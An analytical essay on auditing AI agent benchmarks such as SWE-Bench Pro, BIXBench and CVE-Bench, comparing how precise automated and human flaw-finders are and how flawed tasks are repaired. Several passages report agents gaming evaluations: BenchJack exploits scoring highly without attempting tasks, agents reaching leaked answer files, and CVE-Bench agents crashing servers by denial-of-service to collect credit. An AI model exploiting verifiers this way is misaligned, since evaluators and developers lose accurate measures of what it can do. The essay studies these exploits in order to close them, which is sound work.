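Dan and colleagues ran two audits of SWE-Bench Pro that flagged 200 of its 731 tasks. They hired 23 engineers, who spent 404 hours checking every flag. Each flag went to an engineer who used the task's programming language professionally. For each claim, the engineer recorded whether it held, partly held or didn't hold, and cited the file and line that settled the question. High-priority flags got a second independent review and then a third from the project team.

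The flags were wrong on 45 of the 200 tasks. On 69, the gap was in the instruction, so the engineers edited it. On another 73, the tests, grading scripts or container needed fixing, and the engineers set the task aside. The other 13 tasks don't fall into these groups, so between 142 and 155 tasks had a flag that was at least partly correct, a precision of 71% to 78%. This range is approximate because later reviews overturned a few of the decisions. The model's raw flags were probably less precise, since a person had looked through the file audit's flags before the engineers saw them.

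Leakage flags were the least reliable. They account for 26 of the 45 rejections, while the engineers corrected only 18 tasks for leakage flags that were correct. This gives a precision of roughly 41% (18 of 44). The team also repaired four leaking instructions in tasks it then dropped before release, and including them raises the precision to 46% (22 of 48). The 18 includes flags that were only partly correct, and it may omit some smaller leaks because each repaired task counts only under its main flaw.

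Even so, the engineers rejected roughly half of the leakage flags but only about one in seven of the others, a gap too large to be explained by counting. A likely reason is that a fair instruction has to disclose some of what the tests check. Adding "in alphabetical order" to the email task's instruction repairs the mismatch, but an auditor comparing the new instruction with the test could flag it for revealing the expected output.

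### What the false alarms were about

BenchGuard's findings on BIXBench had lower precision. Of the 383 findings from its five models, 111 matched one of the experts' 24 issues at least partially. Tu and colleagues sorted the other 272:

| Type of finding | Number |
|---|---|
| Complaint about scoring, with no demonstrated harm | 112 |
| Objection to a defensible scientific choice | 48 |
| Request for information that the agent already receives | 44 |
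| Valid clarification that doesn't affect scoring | 44 |
| Strong sign of a flaw missing from the experts' list | 24 |

If the 111 matches and 24 strong signs are all real, 35% of the findings point to real flaws. The share ranges from 28% for GPT-5.4 to 42% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. These figures count every finding a model reported, including its least confident ones, so they aren't directly comparable with the 71% to 78% for screened flags on SWE-Bench Pro.

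Low precision matters less if people can dismiss false alarms quickly, as they did with the 348 marker-word matches in AppSci-Bench. Sorting the 272 findings took less than an hour, or at most about 13 seconds each on average. Tu and colleagues say reviewers could dismiss most findings at a glance because each one cites its evidence. But a reviewer working that fast could easily mistake a subtle flaw for a false alarm.

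### A flaw that the experts missed

The 24 strong signs come from only five tasks, because the same problems appear in several models' reports. One question is about jackdaws, but the reference answer seems to describe a zebra finch. In another task, the scoring program strips the minus sign from a number. A third has a numeric range with its ends reversed. A fourth requires genes filtered by adjusted p-value, a measure of statistical significance, but the reference solution filters only by how much their activity changed.

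The fifth is the task whose reference program leaves out samples KL3 and WL3. All five models flagged the omission, but the experts missed it. Tu and colleagues suggest that the program's author knew of a methodological reason to leave the samples out. Either stating the omission in the question or keeping the samples would fix the task.

Tu and colleagues don't call the result precision because comparing findings with the experts' revisions counts this one against all five models. Nobody has confirmed the five flaws, but anyone can check this one by reading the question and one line of the program.

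### Two groups of reviewers at OpenAI

OpenAI's separate audit of SWE-Bench Pro shows that precision depends on who does the checking. An automated filter flagged 286 of the 731 tasks, and two groups then examined them. In one, agents investigated each flagged task several times, and a researcher read their summaries and made the final judgement. In the other, five software engineers reviewed each task.

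After an investigation, a researcher judged 200 of the 286 tasks the filter flagged to be broken, while engineers judged 249 of the same tasks broken. The filter's precision was therefore 70% by the researcher's judgement and 87% by the engineers'. OpenAI's count of 200 is unrelated to the 200 tasks in Dan's review, which engineers had not yet checked.

The engineers and the agent pipeline also disagreed about what was wrong. Among the categories that the pipeline assigned, the engineers' judgements overlapped in 74% of cases. The engineers gave a task several labels more often than the pipeline did. They differed most over tests that check too little, which the pipeline chose as the main problem in 4.1% of the benchmark and the engineers in 9.4%.

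OpenAI concludes that the agent pipeline was conservative and undercounted overlapping problems, which may be right, but the higher human count doesn't establish it. The engineers reviewed only tasks that the filter had already flagged, with no presumed-sound tasks included to measure how often they would fault a good one. They formed a first opinion independently but could then read the pipeline's analysis. Almost any set of tests leaves something unchecked, so a thorough reviewer can nearly always find a gap, and it is harder to judge whether the gap matters. Running the tests on incomplete fixes and alternative correct solutions could settle some of these disagreements.

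Human annotators can also agree and still be wrong. *ELT-Bench-Verified* (Zanoli, Giovannini and colleagues, 2026) audited a benchmark in which agents load data into a warehouse and transform it into tables. Three annotators judged whether the agent or the benchmark caused each of 50 column mismatches, and they agreed closely (Fleiss' kappa of 0.85). But they all worked from the same reports, which a language model had written, so an error in a report could lead all three to the same mistake.

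Totals for SWE-Bench Pro vary widely between audits:

| Audit | Who made the final decision | Tasks with a flaw | Share of 731 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ABA, major issues | Language model | 85 | 12% |
| OpenAI, agent pipeline | Researcher | 200 | 27% |
| ABA, major and minor issues | Language model | 227 | 31% |
| OpenAI, human reviewers | Five engineers per task | 249 | 34% |
| SWE-Bench Pro V2 | Engineers and project team | 480 | 66% |

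Much of the difference comes from what each audit counts. The V2 total includes 247 tasks whose main fault was in the grading scripts or container. Without them, the total is 233 tasks, or 32%, close to OpenAI's results. The two audits may still have flagged different tasks.

### What ABA's flags imply about prevalence

ABA found at least one major issue in 25.7% of the 34,285 tasks it audited from their files. To check its precision, Wang and colleagues reviewed 56 major findings by hand. They fully confirmed 73% and at least partly confirmed 91%. For 30 minor findings, the figures were 63% and 83%.

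One confirmed finding concerns a multiple-choice question about a painting of the Annunciation by Fra Angelico. According to the answer key, he painted it for a royal palace. ABA identified it as a fresco from the convent of San Marco in Florence. The correct answer is therefore "religious institution", and a model that chooses it is marked wrong.

Multiplying 25.7% by the two confirmation rates suggests that between 19% and 23% of the tasks have a major flaw. This estimate is weak. The 73% rate comes from only 56 findings, so its 95% confidence interval runs from about 60% to 83%. The calculation also applies a confirmation rate for findings to a percentage of tasks. ABA reported 14,024 major issues in 8,819 tasks, and a task with several findings is flawed even if only one of them is real. Finally, the calculation omits the flaws that ABA missed. These last two problems would make 19% too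 low.

ABA's measured precision could be too high because of how the sample was chosen. The reviewed findings came from 12 prominent benchmarks, none of them from the medical or safety groups, which had the highest flag rates (about 42% each) and together contain more than a third of all the tasks with major issues. ABA flagged 115 of 116 tasks in PrefCleanBench and 197 of 200 in BenchmarkCards, both safety benchmarks. Either all the tasks in each benchmark share a fault, or ABA's criteria don't suit benchmarks of that kind. A review of ten findings from each would probably show which.

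The evidence therefore supports the claim that major flaws are common in well-known benchmarks, but it does not establish a precise rate for benchmarks in general. ABA also audited only a sample of tasks from most large benchmarks, so 25.7% is an average over the tasks it audited.

Some of the reviewers' rejections are debatable too. In one task from Toolathlon, a benchmark of office and research work, an agent has to list sources for 20 AI models and give official pages priority. ABA reported that for Stable Diffusion 1.5, the scoring accepts only an individual user's copy on GitHub, so an agent that follows the rule fails. The human reviewer rejected this finding, and Wang and colleagues don't say why. The finding quotes both the rule and the accepted address, and it seems plausible as written.

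### Repairing, discarding or leaving a task unresolved

Once a flaw is confirmed, the maintainers have to choose what to change. Of the 200 tasks flagged in Dan's review, 68 were repaired, 43 were left unchanged and 89 were discarded. The team refuse to edit a test to suit an instruction because, they argue, weakening a test changes what the benchmark measures. Under this cautious rule, they lose some tasks that a small change to a test could have saved.

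Zanoli and colleagues changed the scoring scripts to accept equivalent formats, such as different ways of writing true and false, and to ignore row order where it didn't matter. They removed 30 columns whose reference values no reasonable query could reproduce. They left ambiguous descriptions as they were, arguing that agents should be able to handle uncertainty. That argument would be stronger if the agent could ask a question or find the intended meaning somewhere, because otherwise it can pass only by guessing correctly.

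The type of repair also determines whether old results remain usable. Xiao and Cai (2026), in *Follow the Policy, Fail the Benchmark*, separate corrections that allow saved responses to be rescored from those that require new runs. In the email task, the task's author could make the test ignore order and rescore every saved copy of `emails.txt`. If the author instead adds "in alphabetical order" to the instruction, the agents have to run again, because they might have written a different file had they seen the new instruction.

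Rescoring can greatly change a benchmark's results. In a set of 96 tax questions from LegalBench, the scoring program deleted decimal points from answers, so $259,487.13 became 25,948,713. After Xiao and Cai corrected this and rescored the same responses, the share of accepted answers rose by more than 80 percentage points for each of three models.

Sometimes the evidence shows that a task is flawed but not how to correct it. In PolicyGuardBench, a model judges whether an agent's actions broke a policy. The benchmark's stricter test set contains 60 groups of identical inputs with conflicting labels. If a model always gives the same answer to the same input, its answers must differ from at least 61 of these labels. Xiao and Cai did not change the labels because nothing in the tasks shows which are right. In another benchmark, they rejected a proposed label change as a false alarm.

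*HLE-Verified* (2026) reviewed the 2,500 questions of Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert-level academic questions, and kept 668 unchanged. It repaired and rechecked 1,143, and put the remaining 689 in a formal "uncertain" category because the available experts and evidence couldn't settle them. This is better than forcing a verdict, since a wrong correction can introduce an error into a sound question.

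A repair can also introduce a new bug. *Auditing the Audit* (2026) describes a program that could read only 44% of a model's answers to TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, and marked the rest wrong. The repair switched to a format that always listed the correct options first, which inflated the score of any model with a slight bias toward early options. One early run scored a perfect 1.000. The team found the new bug only by inspecting the probabilities behind individual results. It now requires this inspection after every scoring fix, along with a test that fails if the original bug is still there.

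### Blind re-implementation

An engineer who edits an instruction has usually seen the tests and the reference solution, and so may overlook details missing from the new text, as the original author did with the old text. Dan and colleagues therefore gave each edited instruction to a second engineer who had seen neither the original task nor the reference patch. That engineer wrote a solution from the edited text, and the team kept the edit only if the solution passed the hidden tests.

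In the email task, the second engineer would read "write the distinct addresses in alphabetical order, one per line", produce a sorted file and pass. If the editor had written only "in a consistent order", the engineer might keep the original order and fail, which would show that the edit was inadequate.

A pass shows that one competent engineer could write an accepted solution from the instruction, but not that most would. An engineer who habitually used `sort -u` would pass the email task even if the instruction still didn't specify the order. Having two or three engineers attempt each task would give stronger evidence but cost more. The method can't detect leaks, because an instruction that contained the whole solution would be the easiest to implement. It also doesn't show whether the tests accept bad work.

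*SWE-Bench Pro Verified*, the other repair of the benchmark, checked its edits with trial runs by models instead. This is cheaper, but a model may remember the original fix from training and pass despite an incomplete instruction. At least one frontier model has solved each of V2's 642 tasks, which Dan and colleagues take as independent confirmation that all are solvable. Those models may also have remembered the fixes, and Dan and colleagues acknowledge that their protocol doesn't prevent memorization.

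### Scores after removing flagged tasks

If flagged tasks wrongly reject good work, removing them should raise scores. Wang and colleagues tested this on public leaderboards by removing the tasks that ABA had flagged from files and transcripts together. Average scores rose by 9.9 points on SWE-bench Verified and 9.6 on Terminal-Bench 2. The leading entries changed as follows:

| Benchmark and leading entry | All tasks | Without major issues | Without major or minor issues |
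|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified, Sonar Foundation Agent with Claude 4.5 Opus | 79.2% | 84.1% | 90.8% |
| Terminal-Bench 2, Codex with GPT-5.5 | 82.2% | 87.7% | 90.8% |

Removing all flagged tasks also changed the rankings on SWE-bench Verified. The top three agents kept their places, but one agent rose from 15th to 7th and another fell from 5th to 13th. Those two agents had been only two percentage points, or ten tasks, apart, so even a modest change to the task set could reorder them.

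A higher score after removal doesn't prove that the removed tasks were flawed. Let *p* be an agent's original pass rate, *r* the share of tasks removed, and *q* the agent's pass rate on the removed tasks. The new score is

(p − r × q) / (1 − r)

Removing tasks raises an agent's score whenever its pass rate on those tasks is lower than its overall pass rate. Suppose an agent passes 80 of 100 tasks, and an auditor removes 20 tasks, of which the agent had passed 10. Its score rises from 80% to 87.5% (70 of 80). The score would rise by the same amount if the 20 removed tasks were fair but hard.

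### Flagging tasks because models fail them

The danger is greatest when reviewers flag tasks because models failed them. Auditing failures tends to miss leaks and weak tests, which inflate scores, so the resulting corrections only raise scores.

Zanoli's audit has this problem. It covered 660 columns scored as mismatched and none scored as correct. The team blamed the benchmark for 33.0% of the mismatches, and after the corrections the same agent's score rose from 22.66% to 32.51%. Many of the corrections are surely justified, but each one either accepted more answers or removed a failed column, so the score could not have fallen. OpenAI's audit of the SWE-bench Verified tasks that o3 couldn't consistently solve has a related limitation.

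When Nadgir, Kapoor and colleagues revised the hardest version of CORE-Bench in *Life After Benchmark Saturation* (2026), they checked failed attempts for correct work and successful ones for faulty methods or calculations. They also checked all attempts for answers that the agent could read from existing files. They found 15 tasks with errors and 20 that allowed shortcuts. An audit of failures alone would probably have missed most of the shortcuts.

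When repairs cover both kinds of flaw, scores can fall as well as rise. After the ScienceAgentBench team repaired tasks that BenchGuard had flagged, four of five reported results rose by 0.3 to 2.0 points and one fell by 1.9. These changes are small enough that chance could explain some of them.

On most of the benchmarks Wang and colleagues compared, a substantial share of the extra flags from ABA's transcript audit fell on tasks the agent had passed, so the audit does not simply flag failures. Seeing a failure could still make the auditor more likely to flag a task. A stronger test would hide the outcome from the auditor and check whether the flags changed.

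Failures are still a good place to look for flaws. For V2's Hard split, Dan and colleagues started from tasks that at least two of five model families had failed, and chose 51 after an expert review. In the final review, reviewers edited the instructions for 39 of those 51 tasks (76%), compared with about 18% across the whole release. Reviewers may have read the Hard tasks more carefully, but the difference is large. Estimating the benchmark's flaw rate from those 51 tasks would therefore have given a figure that was far too high, and a test of difficulty published before the edits would also have measured the effect of unclear instructions.

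## Whether detection requires understanding what a task is meant to test

Hamin and Edelman, in *Cheating On AI Agent Evaluations*, define cheating as exploiting a gap between what a task "is intended to measure and its implementation". A task's files contain the implementation, but they don't always record the intention. This suggests an argument that fixed patterns can't find specification mismatches and answer leaks in general:

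1. A specification mismatch is a difference between what an instruction means and what the verifier accepts.
2. Whether a piece of information is a leak depends on how the task's author meant the agent to reach the answer.
3. A fixed pattern responds only to form, such as a word, a file's location or the structure of a program.
4. The same form can occur in a flawed task and a sound one, and the same flaw can take many forms.
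5. Fixed patterns alone therefore can't separate flawed tasks from sound ones in general.

Even if this argument is right, pattern matching can catch many flaws, such as future commits in a version history. The dispute is over how much it can catch without help from someone who knows what the task is for.

### Flawed and sound tasks that look alike

Aggarwal and Hu's prompt for their reviewing models includes two invented tasks whose tests check for a value missing from the instruction. In one, the instruction is to give a clear error when someone exports to an unknown format, and the test accepts only the message `Unsupported format: 'xls'`. In the other, the instruction is a report that `round_half(2.5)` returns 2.0 instead of 3.0, and the test also checks that `round_half(-2.5)` returns −3.0. A program that searched for unmentioned values would flag both tasks, but Aggarwal and Hu count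 only the exact error message as a flaw, because they think a careful reader would infer −3.0.

Even that is debatable, because the instruction is consistent with both rounding halves away from zero, which turns −2.5 into −3, and rounding them upward, which turns it into −2. A reviewer needs to know what the function is for to choose between them, and searching for missing values won't reveal that.

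Whether a detail counts as a leak also depends on what the task is meant to test. Yang and colleagues searched bug reports for the exact name or path of a file that the fix changed. They found a match in 63 of 199 benchmark reports (31.7%) and 57 of 199 comparison reports from outside the benchmark (28.6%). People who report bugs evidently name the right file quite often, so a match doesn't show that the benchmark gives away more than a real project would. Naming the file is a leak if the benchmark tests whether agents can find the faulty file, but ordinary background if it tests whether they can repair it. The search also misses reports that describe the file without naming it, so Yang and colleagues call their rates lower bounds.

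### Rules that already contain the intent

A program can check whether an agent is able to open WebArena's answer file even if the program has no knowledge of websites or shopping. Setting up the check still requires understanding the task, because somebody has to know that the file holds the answers and that agents are meant to browse the websites instead. That person tells the program that the file is off limits, and the program can then apply the rule to every new version of the benchmark without anyone having to think about the intent again.

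*Self-Reflective APIs* (2026), which studies how error messages help agents recover from mistakes, describes a similar check. It lists the corrections that the benchmark's validator would accept, then searches for them in every field the model can see. The original error messages revealed answers. The redesigned ones contain only a diagnosis, such as that the agent needs "a specific certified gluten-free flour brand", without naming the brand. A string search can keep the name out of the messages, but a person had to decide that they could reveal the need for a special flour but not which one.

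A designer can't avoid such decisions by applying one rule to all tasks, that the agent must never be able to reach the answer. Wang and colleagues come close to this rule with BenchJack's class of "answers shipped with the test", which covers any reference solution that the agent can reach, whether in a local file or at a public web address. The rule works for WebArena and for the leftover folder in the email task. But if a task asks for the termination date in a contract, the agent has to read the answer in the contract, while the same date in a file of expected outputs would be a leak. An exception for "files the agent is meant to read" would fix the rule, but applying it requires knowing what the task's author intended.

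Detection often requires only a rough idea of what a task is meant to test. BenchJack's exploits score highly without attempting the tasks, which no sensible benchmark author would count as success. Wang and colleagues also ran a version that alternates attacks with repairs, and it reduced the share of tasks that BenchJack could exploit from nearly 100% to under 10% on four benchmarks without fatal design flaws. A rough idea isn't enough in cases like the D-Tale secret key, where the model attacked the server but skipped a step that may have been part of the test.

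### Catching known cases by their form

The Berkeley pipeline seems to be stronger evidence against the argument. According to the researchers' post, *Fake Scores, Real Consequences*, both of its detectors reached 100% on the catalog of 50 known issues, including the one that uses no language model. If that detector caught specification mismatches by itself, as the wording suggests, then detecting those 50 issues did not require understanding.

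But the researchers had tuned the detectors on those same issues, and a rule that matches the form of known cases may miss new ones. For example, a rule that flags any line-by-line comparison would catch the email task but miss the same hidden ordering requirement in a test that compares two lists inside a data file.

A better test would use new tasks in matched pairs. The two tasks in a pair would share a verifier and environment, but only one task's instruction would state what the verifier requires, and the wording would vary from pair to pair. A tool that had learned only the form of the verifier would give both tasks the same verdict. No published evaluation of these tools uses such pairs.

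### Writing instructions as formal specifications

Task authors could write instructions as formal specifications instead of in ordinary language. A formal specification states exactly what counts as correct in a language that a program can check. A solver could then compare the specification with the test, as it can for the email task once someone has written the conditions for S and P. This would remove much of the guesswork, but someone would still have to work out what the task is intended to require and write that as a specification.

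Agarwal, Neamtu and colleagues (2026), in *Verus-SpecGym*, measure how well language models do this. They call a specification faithful if it accepts exactly the behavior that the informal description allows. Suppose that, according to the description, a program must find the first position of 20 in the list 10, 20, 20, 20, 30, which is 1 when counting from zero. A specification that requires only that the position contain a 20 would also accept 3. Verus, a tool that checks programs in the Rust language, could then prove that a program returning 3 meets its specification, even though the program is wrong.

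The benchmark has 581 problems from the programming contest site Codeforces. Agarwal and colleagues convert each model-written specification into code and run it on the contest's official tests and on "hacks", inputs that competitors devised to break one another's programs. The best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, wrote specifications that passed every test for 77.8% of the problems. The other two closed models did so for 51.1% and 57.8%. Problem difficulty doesn't fully explain the failures. When Agarwal and colleagues had GPT-5.3 Codex write ordinary programs for 187 problems it had specified incorrectly, it solved 153 of them (82%).

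They also had GPT-5.3 Codex judge its own specifications by reading them. It approved 49 (26%) of the 191 that the tests had shown to be wrong. A judge from a different company might have done better, because a model that misreads a problem when writing a specification may misread it the same way when checking one. Newer models might also do better. A specification can also pass all the tests and still be unfaithful to the problem in a case they don't cover. The tests work as well as they do because people who understood the problems wrote them, so the evaluator also depends on human intent, in the form of examples.

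In benchmarks for the proof checker Lean, each mathematics problem is written as a formal statement, and Lean checks whether a model's proof establishes it. Ammanamanchi, Bhat and Biderman (2026) point out in *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking* that Lean doesn't check whether the statement expresses the problem its author intended. They wrote programs that search for common faults and ran them on 13 versions of five benchmarks. The programs produced 4,833 findings, with some duplicates because the versions overlap. For 398 of these findings, the programs also produced a machine-checkable certificate that the statement was defective.

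These certificates are possible because some intentions are the same for every problem. No author wants a theorem that is false, or one whose conditions contradict each other so that any conclusion follows. A program can check for both regardless of what the problem is about. Most of the other findings depend on the intention behind the particular problem. In Lean's natural numbers, for example, 2 − 3 equals 0. A program can flag every subtraction that might go below zero, but it can't determine whether the author intended the result to be zero.

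Statements that are true but too easy are harder to catch. One problem requires a proof of an inequality and the cases in which equality holds, but the formal version leaves out the equality cases. In another case, the AI system Aristotle solved Erdős Problem 124 because the formal statement was weaker than the mathematician Paul Erdős had intended. Nobody had noticed the difference until Aristotle found a trivial proof.

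For such errors, Ammanamanchi and colleagues gave language models the original problem, the formal version and a description of one kind of error. They tested six kinds of error on 92 problems, for 552 checks in total. GPT-5.2 had a recall of 91%, a precision of 24% and an accuracy of 54.6%, which implies that it reported an error in about 320 checks and was right about 77 times. Reporting the same number of errors at random would have given a recall of about 58% and a precision of about 15%. The model therefore did better than chance at comparing the two versions, but its reports would need checking before anyone acted on them. It was better at detecting a wrong definition (an F1 score of 0.54) than a mistranslated statement (0.15).

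Sometimes the original text is wrong too. A problem in ProverBench concerns whole numbers that satisfy x² + y² − 1 = 4xy. It defines u as y − 2x and gives the solutions as x + u√3 = (2 + √3)ⁿ. For n = 1, this gives x = 2 and y = 5, which makes the left side of the equation 28 and the right side 40. The author swapped x and u, and the formal version repeats the mistake. A reviewer who only compared the two versions would miss the error because they agree on this formula, but checking the arithmetic reveals it.

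An author can also give the agent the formal specification as the instruction. The verifier then can't contain a hidden requirement, because the agent sees exactly what it has to satisfy. This makes the task fair, but not necessarily valid. Aristotle proved the statement it was given, but that proof was little evidence that it could solve Erdős's problem. A formal specification also doesn't prevent leakage, since a copied answer satisfies it too.

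### Whether language models recognize intent

An auditor mainly needs a model's verdicts to be right when a task's form doesn't settle whether it is flawed. Whether the model understands intent in some deeper sense matters less. Aggarwal and Hu offer the best evidence that such verdicts are often right. Their two reviewer models judge only whether the tests would reject a reasonable fix, not what the task's author wanted. On 206 tasks not used to develop the prompt, the models jointly flagged 100 of 112 tasks with known flaws (89%) and 4 of 94 sound ones (4%).

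Aggarwal and Hu then checked the flags by running code. They had Claude Opus 5.5 loosen the flagged tests, changing only requirements that the instruction left open, and regraded 2,186 patches that had failed the original tests. With the loosened tests, 61% passed. When they forced the model to loosen tests that neither reviewer had flagged, 29% passed. When they let it decline, it left the tests unchanged for all 79 of those tasks. Opus 5.5 was also one of the two reviewers, and a patch can pass a loosened test and still be wrong, so 61% is an upper limit on wrongful rejections among these patches. But the gap between 61% and 29% is hard to explain unless the flags reflect a real difference between the tests. However, the known cases were clear, and nobody has measured how well the reviewers do on borderline tasks.

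The transcript scanners that Mohl and colleagues built did much worse on unusual benchmarks. For example, they raised false alarms on CVE-Bench, where searching for secrets is part of the task. CORE-Bench deliberately leaves some Python packages out of the environment, because setting up the software is part of reproducing a study. GPT-5.4 frequently reported the missing packages as environment faults, while Claude Sonnet 4.6, given the same prompt, correctly treated their absence as intentional.

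Since Sonnet got this right, the transcripts must have contained some clue to what the designers intended. But Sonnet's scanner also missed most of the real tool failures, so it may have got this right partly because it rarely flags them. GPT-5.4's misreading of τ²-bench conversations as leaks has a simpler explanation. None of the transcripts used to develop the scanners included a conversation with a user, so nobody had discovered that the prompt needed to mention such conversations.

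These mistakes seem to come more from missing information than from an inability to use it. A person who had never heard of CVE-Bench might also be alarmed to see an agent searching a server for secrets. CAISI's reviewer models improved when it gave them the intended solutions, which supports the same explanation.

Knowing that a feature is intentional doesn't always settle whether it is a flaw, because an intended feature can still defeat the benchmark's purpose. Mohl and colleagues note that trouble with the environment was by far the most common reason for failure on CORE-Bench's medium tasks. The designers meant agents to install the packages, but if most agents fail at that step, the score is weak evidence of whether they can reproduce a paper's results.

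### Intent in the files and intent known only to the author

Detecting a mismatch usually takes less knowledge of the author's intent than repairing it. In the email task, anyone who reads English and a little code can see that the instruction allows any order but the test accepts only one. Nobody can tell from the files whether the author wanted alphabetical order, because the command `sort -u` would be a natural choice either way.

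| Question | Where a reviewer can find the answer |
|---|---|
| Does the email test require an order that the instruction omits? | The instruction and the test |
| Should the author change the instruction or the test? | Only from the author |
| Are CORE-Bench's missing packages a fault? | The benchmark's description |
| May a CVE-Bench agent read the target's source code? | The evaluator's rules, if they cover it |
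| Why does the BIXBench program leave out samples KL3 and WL3? | Only from the author |

Whether something is a leak depends on the task author's intent more often than whether something is a mismatch, because instructions usually describe the result and not the permitted ways of reaching it. This may partly explain why engineers rejected leakage flags more than any other kind when Dan and colleagues had them check SWE-Bench Pro. The argument is therefore not equally strong for mismatches and leaks. To detect a mismatch, a reviewer needs to understand wording that is in the files, but detecting a leak may require a fact that isn't there, in which case a better language model doesn't help.

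Some requirements are written down outside the task. Zhang and colleagues give the example of a refund, where company policy may require the agent to get confirmation first and report back afterwards, although the task's text mentions neither. When their system, Veritas, writes a verifier for a task where it can check the conversation, it first searches a library of 19,603 rules from finance, law, airlines and banking for those that apply. These rules give Veritas knowledge that an expert would have, but they wouldn't reveal why one biologist dropped two samples.

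### Written statements of intent

Authors could record the missing facts when they write a task. According to Zhang and colleagues, τ²-bench tasks already include the author's statement of what the task tests. A fuller statement for the email task might read: "This task tests whether an agent can remove duplicates from a list. The agent may read `contacts.txt` and install software, but it may not read a finished copy of the output. Any order is acceptable."

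This statement would give a program the list of permitted files it needs to report the leftover folder. A reviewer could also see from the statement that the test should change and the instruction is fine.

The intended route matters as much as the permitted information. On CVE-Bench, some agents got credit for crashing the target server with a generic denial-of-service attack, which overwhelms a server without using the vulnerability that the task names. The verifier had checked for the crash but not its cause. Hamin and Edelman found successes of this kind in at least 4.8% of their CVE-Bench logs. CAISI now states in its prompt that agents must exploit the named vulnerability and that crashing the server any other way counts as a failure. A person or model can enforce this rule by reading the transcript, but the verifier alone can't.

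A public statement would also make scores easier to compare. CAISI had been running SWE-bench Verified with internet access while other evaluators ran it without. The benchmark's documentation didn't clearly specify a setting, so CAISI learned of the difference from transcripts the others had posted. It therefore recommends that developers document which resources agents should have and which rules the prompt should contain.

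Written statements also have limits. An author who thinks alphabetical order is too obvious to mention in the instruction will probably leave it out of the statement too. The statement can also disagree with the tests, and it can become a leak if the agent sees the wrong parts of it. In *Self-Reflective APIs*, the program that ran the benchmark copied each task's description and success criteria into the model's prompt. The same author had written the criteria and the validator, so the criteria reflected what the validator would accept. An author should therefore give the agent the rules but show any description of the solution only to reviewers.

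CAISI gives no figures for the effect of its clearer rules, so it is unclear how much such statements would improve detection. An experiment could measure this by having the same reviewer audit the same tasks with and without a statement, and counting leaks and mismatches separately. If the distinction between meaning and private intent is right, the statement should help the reviewer detect leaks much more than mismatches.
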